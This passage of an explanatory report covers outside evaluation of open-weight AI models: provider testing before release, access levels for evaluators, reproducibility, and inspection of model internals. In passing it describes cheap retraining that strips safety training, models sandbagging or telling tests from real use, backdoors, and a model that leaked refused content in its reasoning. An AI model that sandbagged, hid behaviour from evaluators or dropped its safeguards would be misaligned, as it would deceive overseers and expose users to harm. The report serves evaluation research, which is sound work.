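# Third-party evaluation of open-weight AI models and its use by regulators

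## What is an open-weight model, and who evaluates it after release?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known American chatbots mostly run on closed-weight models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own product or interface. The developer of a closed-weight model decides who may examine it and on what terms, and can change or withdraw it at any time. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can test the model without asking, and the developer can no longer withdraw it.

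Government institutes, university researchers, non-profits, companies and ordinary users all test open-weight models after release. The government institutes include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, its term for organisations that develop and release models. Outside testing raises the scientific question of what it can show about a model that any user may alter, and the legal question of how much weight a regulator should give the results when judging the model's risk.

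### What a download contains

A language model predicts what comes next in a text through a very long series of calculations, and its weights are the numbers used in those calculations. Training adjusts the weights, over enormous quantities of text, until the predictions are good. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the outcome of a very resource-intensive process. Anyone who downloads them gets the result of that process without paying for it.

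Running a model requires more than its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as one that includes the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. With these, a user can obtain the probability that the model assigns to every possible next unit of text. A user of a closed-weight model sends text through an interface and gets text back from a hidden procedure. That procedure may involve several models, along with processing before and after them, so a researcher who sees an odd answer often cannot tell which component produced it.

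An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data and training code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check directly what it learned from. Some open-weight models can run on a personal device, but the largest need specialised hardware and considerable skill to run.

"Open source" is a common name for these models, but the missing data and code make it inaccurate for most of them. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the term "fully open source AI" for systems released with everything needed to reproduce them, such as the OLMo models of the research institute Ai2. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a somewhat less demanding definition for AI, which requires "sufficiently detailed data information" but not necessarily the complete data. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral's models are open-weight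 because they come with weights and the code to run them, but without the training data. Even specialists use these terms differently. The same paper classifies OpenAI's GPT-OSS as "partially open", although anyone can download its weights.

A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, even if its licence restricts what users may lawfully do with them. Licence terms also change over time. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation of Chinese models in American business, reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It is doubtful that licences restrain users much. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it. For a risk assessment, what people can technically do with the weights probably matters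 more than what the licence permits.

### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to write a text message that poses as the recipient's bank and asks for a password. Training may have given the model a tendency to refuse such requests. This tendency is a model-level safeguard because it is part of the weights. The provider may also run a filter that scans requests and replies, and may monitor accounts and close one that has sent the same request in forty different wordings. These are system-level safeguards, which run on the provider's computers, outside the weights. A person who downloads the model gets the tendency to refuse but not the filter or the monitoring.

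*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after a model's release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, wrote the framework with the Chinese developer Z.ai, so it is partly a provider's own account of the problem. This claim about safety training needs two qualifications. A company that builds a product on the model can add its own filters, although nobody can oblige every downloader to do so. A provider can also keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, which the framework itself recommends. Safety training is also fragile, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove.

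A provider can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterward, because copies are on other people's machines and the provider has no list of them. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that users can also adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

If a tester finds a serious flaw in a closed-weight model, the provider can correct it for every user at once, whereas a corrected version of an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, so some providers release them in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then opened access more broadly through an interface, and published the full weights only after completing its safety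 evaluations.

### Who makes the leading models, and who uses them

Most of the capable open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.8 from the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. They trail the best closed-weight models by about four months on average, according to a May 2026 entry in *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the non-profit Epoch AI. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France also publish weights.

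Downloads are the usual measure of adoption. In an August 2026 report, Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models, counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models on its site that year, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. These figures appear in CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from China's trade promotion council. Alibaba advertises 3 billion downloads, but according to the notice that figure is cumulative and includes other platforms. Counts of derivatives, the modified versions that others make and publish, also differ. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000 for Qwen. Hugging Face's report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 on its site.

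Neither number shows how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that any request for a model's files counts as a download. Automated software that repeatedly fetches the same small model inflates the total, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers with it adds only one. About three quarters of the downloads they tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Testers of severe risks mostly worry about the largest open-weight models, which are many times that size, so the totals are weak evidence of how widely those models have spread.

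Another measure is the volume of text that models process, counted in tokens (word fragments). OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers rent models, publishes these counts. In the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens recorded, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. OpenRouter's counts probably overstate open models' share of use, since its customers can switch to whichever model is cheapest. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla estimate that open models account for 20% of usage by tokens and 4% of revenue.

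Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency report on the investigation, Chinese models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Both companies said that they had paid the developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them, so spending figures capture little of this use. A tester who finds a flaw in one of these models cannot reliably work out how many people it affects.

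### What evaluators measure

An evaluation tests some property of a model under stated conditions. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, for example whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software and write a program that exploits it. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the model, or the system around it, refuses or blocks harmful use. Developers often run the two in sequence. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes how members first test for dangerous capabilities and then, if the model crosses a threshold, test whether the safeguards work. Little can be inferred from one result about the other, because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still have the knowledge to fulfil it, and a model that knows too little may be harmless even if it refuses nothing.

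Capability results depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model that fails a hacking task on a single attempt may succeed once the tester supplies better instructions, software tools, more computing power or some further training. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, and another tester may get a different result. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few people have both skill in elicitation and deep knowledge of a field such as biology or computer security. Assessors also share few standards, which makes their results difficult to compare.

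### Who does the testing

Evaluators differ in who starts their work, who pays for it, who gives them access to the model, and who decides whether to publish the results. The table shows the usual arrangement for an open-weight model, though individual cases vary, especially in who pays.

| Evaluator | Starts the work | Pays | Grants access | Decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
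| Commissioned evaluators | Provider | Often the provider | Provider | Depends on the terms agreed |
| Government institutes | Institute, sometimes with the provider | Taxpayers | Provider before release, nobody after it | Institute or its government |
| Academics and non-profits | Researchers | Grants and donations | Nobody | Researchers |
| Commercial testers | Tester or client | Tester or client | Nobody | Tester or client |
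| Users | User | User | Nobody | User, who seldom publishes |

Commissioned evaluators are outsiders whose access the provider arranges. The Frontier Model Forum cites METR and Apollo Research as examples of organisations that bring their own methods to such work. Evaluators that use their own methods can still depend on the provider for everything else. According to the Forum, developers decide when and how deeply to involve an assessor, and share only the minimum information necessary, under confidentiality agreements.

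Uncommissioned evaluators need no such arrangement once the weights are public, and for some researchers this determines what they can study. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, that some providers of closed models give special access to researchers who work on defensive security, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. Open models give those academics another way to do this research. The remaining obstacle is cost, since a university group may not be able to afford the hardware to run the largest models.

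The categories fit individual evaluations better than organisations. For example, a government institute may test one model before release by agreement with its provider and another after release without telling anyone. DoorDash, a user, had its engineers download or evaluate models from at least six Chinese developers. The House committees drew on companies' internal records of such evaluations, which are not normally public.

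Rival providers fit none of the rows well. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to a US model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Few organisations have the skill and computing power for such a test, but a company that sells closed models has a commercial interest in showing that an open one is dangerous, even if it is independent of Z.ai. A government body, CAISI's parent institute, also identified the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date.

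## What do providers test before release, and what do they leave out?

Before publishing a model's weights, a provider can still retrain, delay or abandon the model. A serious finding can protect every later user only if it comes before the weights are published. Providers use the time before release very differently, and few publish evidence about what the model could do if other people altered it.

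### From the choice of risks to the published report

Providers first choose which risks to test for. In the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, Tse and colleagues adopt "red lines" for outcomes they consider unacceptable, in areas such as cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI. "Yellow lines" are early warnings that stronger safeguards are needed.

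Providers also choose which risks to examine closely, and the others get less scrutiny. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These experiments covered two of the three categories of risk that OpenAI's safety policy tracks, as METR (2025) noted in a review of the method. For the third, AI self-improvement, OpenAI's model card (the report that accompanies a model) lists more conventional tests of software engineering and research.

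Some of a provider's most useful work comes before training, when it selects the data and decides how large the model will be. Tse and colleagues recommend that providers estimate the "safety gap" at this point. The gap is the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with and without its safeguards. It widens as models get larger, so a provider planning a larger model should expect more harm if somebody removes the safeguards. Outsiders can measure the gap too, but only after release, when the provider can no longer change the model's size or training data.

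During training the provider saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and can test each of them. If a late checkpoint shows an unexpected skill in virology, for example, the provider can search the training data for texts that may have produced it, remove them and train again. An outsider who has only the final weights would find the skill but not its origin. Even providers find it difficult to trace a skill to its source because, as Tse and colleagues point out, researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

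Providers run their main internal tests when a model is nearly finished. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues consider it insufficient to test only the version intended for release, because this gives only a lower bound on what a determined user could obtain. They ask providers to test modified versions too, and to compare the model with existing tools and closed-weight models to estimate how much risk the release would add. A model that explains a laboratory technique no better than a free chatbot adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming on their own. Most current evaluations do not make this comparison systematically.

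The comparison also determines how much testing is reasonable. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, for an open model that exceeds the best closed-weight ones, and only a simplified evaluation for a model well below them. They want the provider to repeat the affected tests after any material change in the model's training data, training methods, architecture, tool use or release method. A good result may still be misleading, because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

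The provider may then bring in commissioned evaluators before it decides on release. The framework sorts models into three zones for this decision:

- In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even for versions that others have altered, and the provider publishes the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the provider restricts or staggers the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or offering the model through an interface while it considers publishing the weights.
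- In the red zone, the provider suspends the release.

Tse and colleagues add that a series of releases can raise total risk substantially even if each one looks acceptable by itself. Few providers have an obvious reason to count the risk from competitors' releases as well as their own.

These zones are recommendations. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*, developers rely solely on their own judgment when deciding whether to release a model, with no shared standards. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety testing, according to the same article, but no outside evaluator could have imposed that delay.

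The last step is the published report. Tse and colleagues recommend that it state whether the model reasons at length before answering, whether safety monitoring covers all of that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. Providers follow no widely used standard for documenting tests of dangerous capabilities, so their reports differ greatly. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked what three reports from spring 2025, among the most detailed of their time, included and omitted about their chemical and biological tests. They argue that such reports help outsiders review a developer's methods. A reader who sees only a score cannot tell whether the developer tried hard to bring out the model's abilities or asked each question once.

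### The RAND review of 37 model families

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, provides the broadest evidence on what open-weight providers leave out. It argues that existing evaluation practices, which developers largely designed for closed-weight models, miss risks specific to open ones. It proposes four "proportional evaluation" approaches, PE1 to PE4, and reviews how providers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all four approaches, and most met none.

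A test designed for closed models can fail for open-weight models. Suppose a provider reports that its chatbot refused 99 of 100 dangerous requests, and suppose a filter on the provider's computers blocked 60 of those 99. The result describes fairly well what users of the closed product would encounter. But someone who downloads the weights runs the model without that filter, and may also retrain it to stop refusing the other 39. Tse and colleagues, citing the RAND review on this point, conclude that the provider has to assess a range of versions that others might make. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal states. These recommendations are the framework's own, and a model family could satisfy some of them without meeting RAND's four approaches.

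The single exception is probably gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as the only frontier open-weight model known to its authors whose provider had reported testing a maliciously retrained version before release. OpenAI released gpt-oss during the period RAND reviewed, and Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on both papers. This evidence is circumstantial, and another family may have met the four approaches by April 2026.

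*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes worst-case assessment of open-weight models under malicious retraining as uncommon. But it cites the RAND review and *Open Technical Problems* for this, so it adds little independent confirmation. Casper also commented on the framework by Tse and colleagues. Much of the criticism therefore comes from a small, overlapping group of researchers, although the other sources don't contradict their main finding.

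The count of 37 gives every model family the same weight, but a missing test matters far more for a model near the frontier than for a small one with little knowledge of biology and no ability to write a working exploit. The count therefore does not translate directly into a level of risk. It also covers practice only up to April 2026, so it excludes Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August.

Cost explains at most part of what providers leave out. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, retraining a model to overcome its safeguards may take only minutes and tens of dollars. Any company that can train a large model should therefore be able to afford a basic test of a modified version. A serious attempt to find the model's highest ability in biology is much more demanding, because it requires suitable training tasks and people who can judge the answers.

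### Does a missing report mean that nobody tested?

Some providers may have run tests they never published. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a collection of records of how developers and others have evaluated AI models, sensibly treats each published evaluation as a claim and each absent field as a claim not made, and regards neither as an error. On this reading, a provider that publishes nothing about biological risk has neither claimed that its model is safe in that respect nor admitted to skipping the test.

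Providers' testing before release can have large gaps. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compares what companies had published by July 2025 in a table, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). One company's entry on cyber offence lists 58 hacking exercises in five categories, three simulated networks and a further set of 39 challenges, while other entries contain only the word "None".

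A provider can test a model and publish little about the tests, as with GLM-5.3. Z.ai says it completed its safety evaluations before release, but Tse and colleagues cite only a company post on X for this claim and give no test results. The post is the company's word about its own conduct, but it is still some evidence that tests took place, and a review of published results alone would miss it.

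Publication can also come late. DeepSeek put the weights of its R1 model online in January 2025, and people had been using the model for eight months when a peer-reviewed paper on it appeared in Nature that September. Tse and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model remains open to manipulation.

A missing report is stronger evidence that a provider didn't test if most providers that test also publish their results. Suppose 50 of 100 providers test for a certain risk and 30 of those publish the results. Of the 70 that publish nothing, 20 have tested, or about 29%. If only 10 of the 50 publish, 40 of the 90 that publish nothing have tested, or about 44%. Both figures are below the 50% of all providers that test, but the second is only slightly below. Nobody knows the true rates for open-weight providers. Companies with reassuring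 results have a commercial reason to publish them, so a missing report is a little more worrying than these figures suggest.

An outside test after release doesn't show whether the provider ran similar tests before release. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai would presumably have seen the same result if it had run similar tasks before release. It may not have run them, or it may have considered the result acceptable. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the model, because they can't check an unpublished test, but it matters more to a regulator who wants to know whether the provider was careless.

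### Apertus 1.5 and DeepSeek V4

Providers can differ widely in what they publish about their testing, as two releases show. The first is Apertus, a family of models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents the second generation, which has models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The report covers performance on safety benchmarks, refusals of harmless requests, and community and external evaluation.

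Before release, the Apertus team also evaluated the models by hand. The report sets out nine areas for this work:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- dual use and insurgency
- information operations
- sexual abuse, including that of children
- offensive cybersecurity
- instructions hidden in images or other inputs
- harmful disinformation
- harmful health advice
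- defamation of private persons

This list is much wider than OpenAI's three categories. It includes harms that would not count as catastrophic but that an ordinary deployer, such as a hospital or a newspaper, is more likely to encounter. Manual testing also has limits, because a few people can try only so many requests and their results depend on their skill and patience.

The Apertus team also published material that outsiders can normally see only with a provider's permission: the training data, the code, the evaluation software and a separate version of the model from each main stage of training after the first. A researcher who finds that the final model refuses too little can test the earlier versions to find the stage at which the tendency appeared or faded. Downloaders must accept a use policy, and the team records their acceptance and can send them updates. This partly solves the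 problem that providers do not know who holds their models, but the team cannot reach people who get a copy from somebody else.

Much less safety information was public for DeepSeek V4, a leading commercial release. The cloud company Ubicloud tested DeepSeek V4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and said that to its knowledge this was the first public study of their safety. This is weak evidence about what the three providers had done, because Ubicloud has services to sell and may have overlooked other work. In some of its tests, the model refused in its visible answer but included the forbidden content in its written reasoning, which users of open models can read. A standard benchmark that grades only the final answer would count these cases as passes, so a safety report that relied on one would miss them.

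Attitude does not explain the whole contrast. Apertus is a public research project with no commercial secrets to protect, and openness is its declared purpose. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones. The more fully documented model is therefore probably the less risky one, whereas ideally riskier models would be tested more.

### On what terms do outsiders test before release?

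A provider that wants outsiders to assess a model before release has to give them access, and can attach conditions. The Frontier Model Forum argues that third-party assessment is useful because outsiders can bring methods and specialist knowledge that the developer lacks. That is a good reason to hire them, but it is mainly about helping the developer, and such help does not by itself give the public a check on the developer.

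OpenAI set out its position on 22 September 2026 in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, reports that it contains four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. In the document, a safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence, with its conditions, assumptions and limits stated. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and must also state the risk that remains.

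OpenAI wants assessors to examine these safety cases across training, evaluation, internal use and release. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether the training methods reward deception or the evasion of restrictions. This last check is valuable because the finished weights do not record what the training rewarded, so an outsider who downloads a model can observe deceptive behaviour but would have to guess at its cause.

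OpenAI also offers "grey box" access, which usually means partial knowledge of a system's internal workings, for testing the safeguards around a model. Assessors would test whether the safeguards can be bypassed and whether they prevent users from gaining dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. This arrangement suits a closed-weight product, but for an open-weight model it would give assessors less access than the public gets on release day, and it would focus on protections that are mostly not included in the download.

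Under the principles, a developer gets time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish, and may ask them to redact parts of their reports. Computer security researchers commonly accept a similar delay so that attackers do not learn of a flaw before it is fixed. This reasoning works well for a closed-weight model or an unreleased open-weight model. It is much weaker after an open-weight model is released, because the provider cannot repair the copies people already have. A delay then mainly gives the provider time to prepare a new version, while companies running the old one miss a warning that might have led them to add a filter. Redaction is clearly justified for details that would help someone make a weapon, but embarrassment alone is a poor reason for it.

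### How independent are commissioned evaluators?

Before releasing gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of its paper on the modified-model tests, with preliminary results. METR examined whether the method could show that the model would reach OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability. It did not fully assess the model's abilities or judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Readers who know only that outside experts reviewed gpt-oss could easily mistake that review for approval.

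OpenAI published which of its reviewers' recommendations it had implemented and which it had not adopted, so others can judge whether the refusals were reasonable. METR published its own account on 23 October 2025, more than two months after the release. The reviewers could influence the tests, and the public could eventually see some of what they had said, but the decision remained OpenAI's throughout.

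Critics of commissioned evaluation mostly object to the conditions evaluators work under, not to their honesty. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. These limits can make an evaluation less rigorous and its conclusions less certain. They also tend to make evaluations understate the danger. An evaluator with three days and no access to the model's internals may miss a dangerous ability, but is much less likely to find one that doesn't exist.

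Providers can argue that unrestricted access would expose trade secrets and security-sensitive details, and that few people are qualified to do the work. OpenAI also says it wants assessors to "reach their own conclusions" about its safeguards. These are fair points about any single evaluation, but they don't address the incentive for an evaluator that depends on a provider for its next assignment to accept a narrow question or agree to a redaction. There is no direct published evidence that this incentive has changed a result, but a successful redaction would leave little evidence.

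Open weights limit this dependence in one respect. Even if a provider persuades its commissioned evaluators to leave out a finding, it cannot stop others from discovering it once they have downloaded the model. This gives the provider a reason to be candid before release, if somebody has the skill and computing power to check afterwards.

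## What can outsiders test with the weights that they cannot test through an interface?

Most people use an AI model through an interface, such as a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers and receive answers. Outsiders who download the weights can examine the model far more closely than an interface allows. But they usually know less about how the provider built and tested it than a well-briefed commissioned evaluator does.

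### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. Black-box access lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations and lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen data. White-box access shows all of those calculations and also lets the evaluator change the training objective.

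The paper defines three levels, each pairing a kind of model access with an amount of information. Each level includes everything in the level above it in the table.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | Queries and written reasoning; versions from earlier stages of training; a version without safety training; a switch to turn filters off | Topics left out of the training data; the provider's standing instructions to the model; brief assurances about internal test results; a description of the safeguards |
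| 2: grey-box | Further training on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks its words; the probabilities of possible words; the filters' verdicts | Methods of the internal tests; the settings and tools in the product |
| 3: white-box | All internal states; custom training goals; the filters themselves | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; the thresholds at which filters act |

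Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators at least 20 business days for the first two levels, in line with the EU's Code of Practice, and longer for the third. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

A downloaded model does not fit neatly into any of these levels. The downloader has nearly all the model access of level 3 and no deadline, but usually lacks two items from level 1: the earlier versions and the version without safety training. The download also lacks the filters. Information is even more limited, because the downloader has only what the provider chose to publish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The Swiss Apertus project is a rare exception.

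*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes access to training data, source code and internal test results separately, as "outside-the-box" access, which an evaluator may lack even with full white-box access. Neither kind of access can replace the other. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator limited to queries would struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, even with the whole training dataset. Conversely, an evaluator who can inspect every weight may still be unable to tell whether the model saw the test questions during training.

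### A version that stays the same

Other people can check a test result only if they can test the same model. James Michaelov of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his co-authors call this the versioning problem in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* Providers of closed models update them often and do not always announce the changes. In one test of identifying prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so outsiders can no longer repeat the test on them.

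An open-weight model can change between its public preview and the release of its weights. Mistral offered a public preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with 1 trillion parameters, in October 2026 (Owen, 2026, *What Mistral Large 4's open weights mean for coders*). It published the weights on 29 October after three more weeks of training, which raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). An evaluator who tested the early preview therefore tested a somewhat different model from the one people can now download.

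Downloaded weights stay the same, and two laboratories can confirm that they have identical copies. Their scores can still differ, because results also depend on the software, hardware and numerical precision used. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it rented, in the lower-precision format that Z.ai appeared to use for customers. To check its set-up for mistakes, it first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. It also found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

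Scores may still vary within one institute. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Two weeks later, CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, written with UK AISI, that gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark. The small difference may come from settings or chance, but another laboratory can investigate it because the weights are public.

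### Which conclusions an interface can support

Michaelov and his co-authors conclude that closed models are currently unsuitable for most research about how models behave. Their argument depends on what a researcher wants to show:

- To show that a system can do something at all, one success through an interface is enough. The same is true of a solution that others can check for themselves, such as a mathematical proof.
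- To measure how well a model performs, the researcher also needs a version that doesn't change.
- To compare models, the researcher must know that each score comes from the model and not from a search tool, a filter or hidden instructions around it.
- To explain behaviour from outputs alone, the researcher also needs information that interfaces usually withhold, such as the probabilities of answers the model did not give.
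- To explain behaviour from a model's internal workings, an interface is no use at all. Weights are sometimes enough, but some questions also require the training data or code.

Testing a closed model through its interface is better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If the model writes a working cyberattack during a test, the evaluator has shown that the system as a whole can do it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a filter may have blocked the output or the provider may change the model the next day.

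It can be hard to tell which model produced a score obtained through an interface. Mozilla notes that the scores it reports for two leading closed models, Fable 5 and Sol, are for deployed systems "with fallbacks", which presumably means that another model handles some of the requests.

The paper's conclusion is a little too strong for evaluators who have a provider's cooperation. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American closed models, it measured the capabilities of versions of the closed models with system-level safeguards switched off. This removed one of the main sources of confusion without requiring CAISI to download the closed models' weights. Other researchers would need the same cooperation to repeat those tests, but anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the GLM-5.2 part.

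### Looking inside the model

The simplest use of the weights is to read the model's word probabilities. Suppose a doctor asks a model for a diagnosis and wants to know how confident it is. The model can write "90% sure", but Michaelov and his co-authors point out that this figure need not match the probabilities the model computed. They know of no current closed model that supplies the full set of those probabilities, though some APIs supply a few.

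Weights also let researchers inspect activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares testing without this view to doing biology without a microscope. It describes methods for identifying activation patterns linked to particular concepts, and for changing a pattern to see whether the answer changes. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its inputs or weights. Unusual sensitivity to one phrase may reveal a backdoor.

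A model may do worse on a test of dangerous capabilities than it could, which is called sandbagging. Evaluators who see only its answers may mistake this for a lack of ability. Charnock and colleagues cite work suggesting that activations can help expose sandbagging. They add that white-box methods have been most useful on open models, and that external evaluators have not yet tried them on closed ones.

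These methods are promising but immature. A detector trained on one kind of deception may miss another, and a pattern that researchers label "lying" may represent something else. Tlaie also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent support for deeper access. Even so, a researcher with the weights can run every test that uses only inputs and outputs, and can add others when those are inconclusive.

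### Training the model further

Users often train open-weight models further for their own purposes, so evaluators have good reason to do the same. A hospital, for example, might train a model on medical notes and want to know whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Tlaie and Farrell recommend comparing a model's safety before and after such changes. Access to the weights also lets outsiders test modified versions of a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

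Outsiders with the weights can train a model further using any method and as much data as their computers can handle. Some closed providers also offer further training through an API, but with limits. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes OpenAI's service in June 2025. Researchers could upload up to 512 megabytes of data unless OpenAI agreed to more, choose among three training methods and adjust a few settings, but they could not see what changed inside the model. This access was enough for some safety research, including an experiment in which training on harmless data weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. However, OpenAI halved the data limit from one gigabyte during Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles's study, which could have disrupted a project already under way.

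### Queries that the provider cannot limit or see

Rare behaviour takes many queries to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 independent attempts. The chance of seeing no dangerous answer in *n* attempts is 0.999 to the power of *n*, which is about 37% for 1,000 attempts and 5% for 3,000. An evaluator limited to 1,000 queries would therefore miss the problem more than a third of the time, while a criminal with a downloaded copy could keep trying. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on queries can prevent evaluators from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result. An evaluator with the weights is limited only by computing power, and may be able to calculate the probability of a short answer directly instead of waiting for it to appear.

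Access through an interface also depends on the provider's spare capacity. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Anyone who had not yet subscribed, including evaluators, had to wait to test the model.

When outsiders test a model through an interface, the provider receives every question. It could then train its next model on those questions, even by accident, and that model's score would overstate its ability. A model on a private server sends nothing out and can run without an internet connection, as Compare the Cloud's *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* (2026) explains. CAISI keeps several of its benchmarks private, and it can run them on a downloaded model without showing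 them to the provider.

Private testing also prevents the provider from recognising an evaluator's account and treating it differently. Such treatment could spoil a test even without bad faith, for example if a security filter blocked the account as suspicious. The model itself may still detect that it is being tested on a private server.

### One test, run both ways

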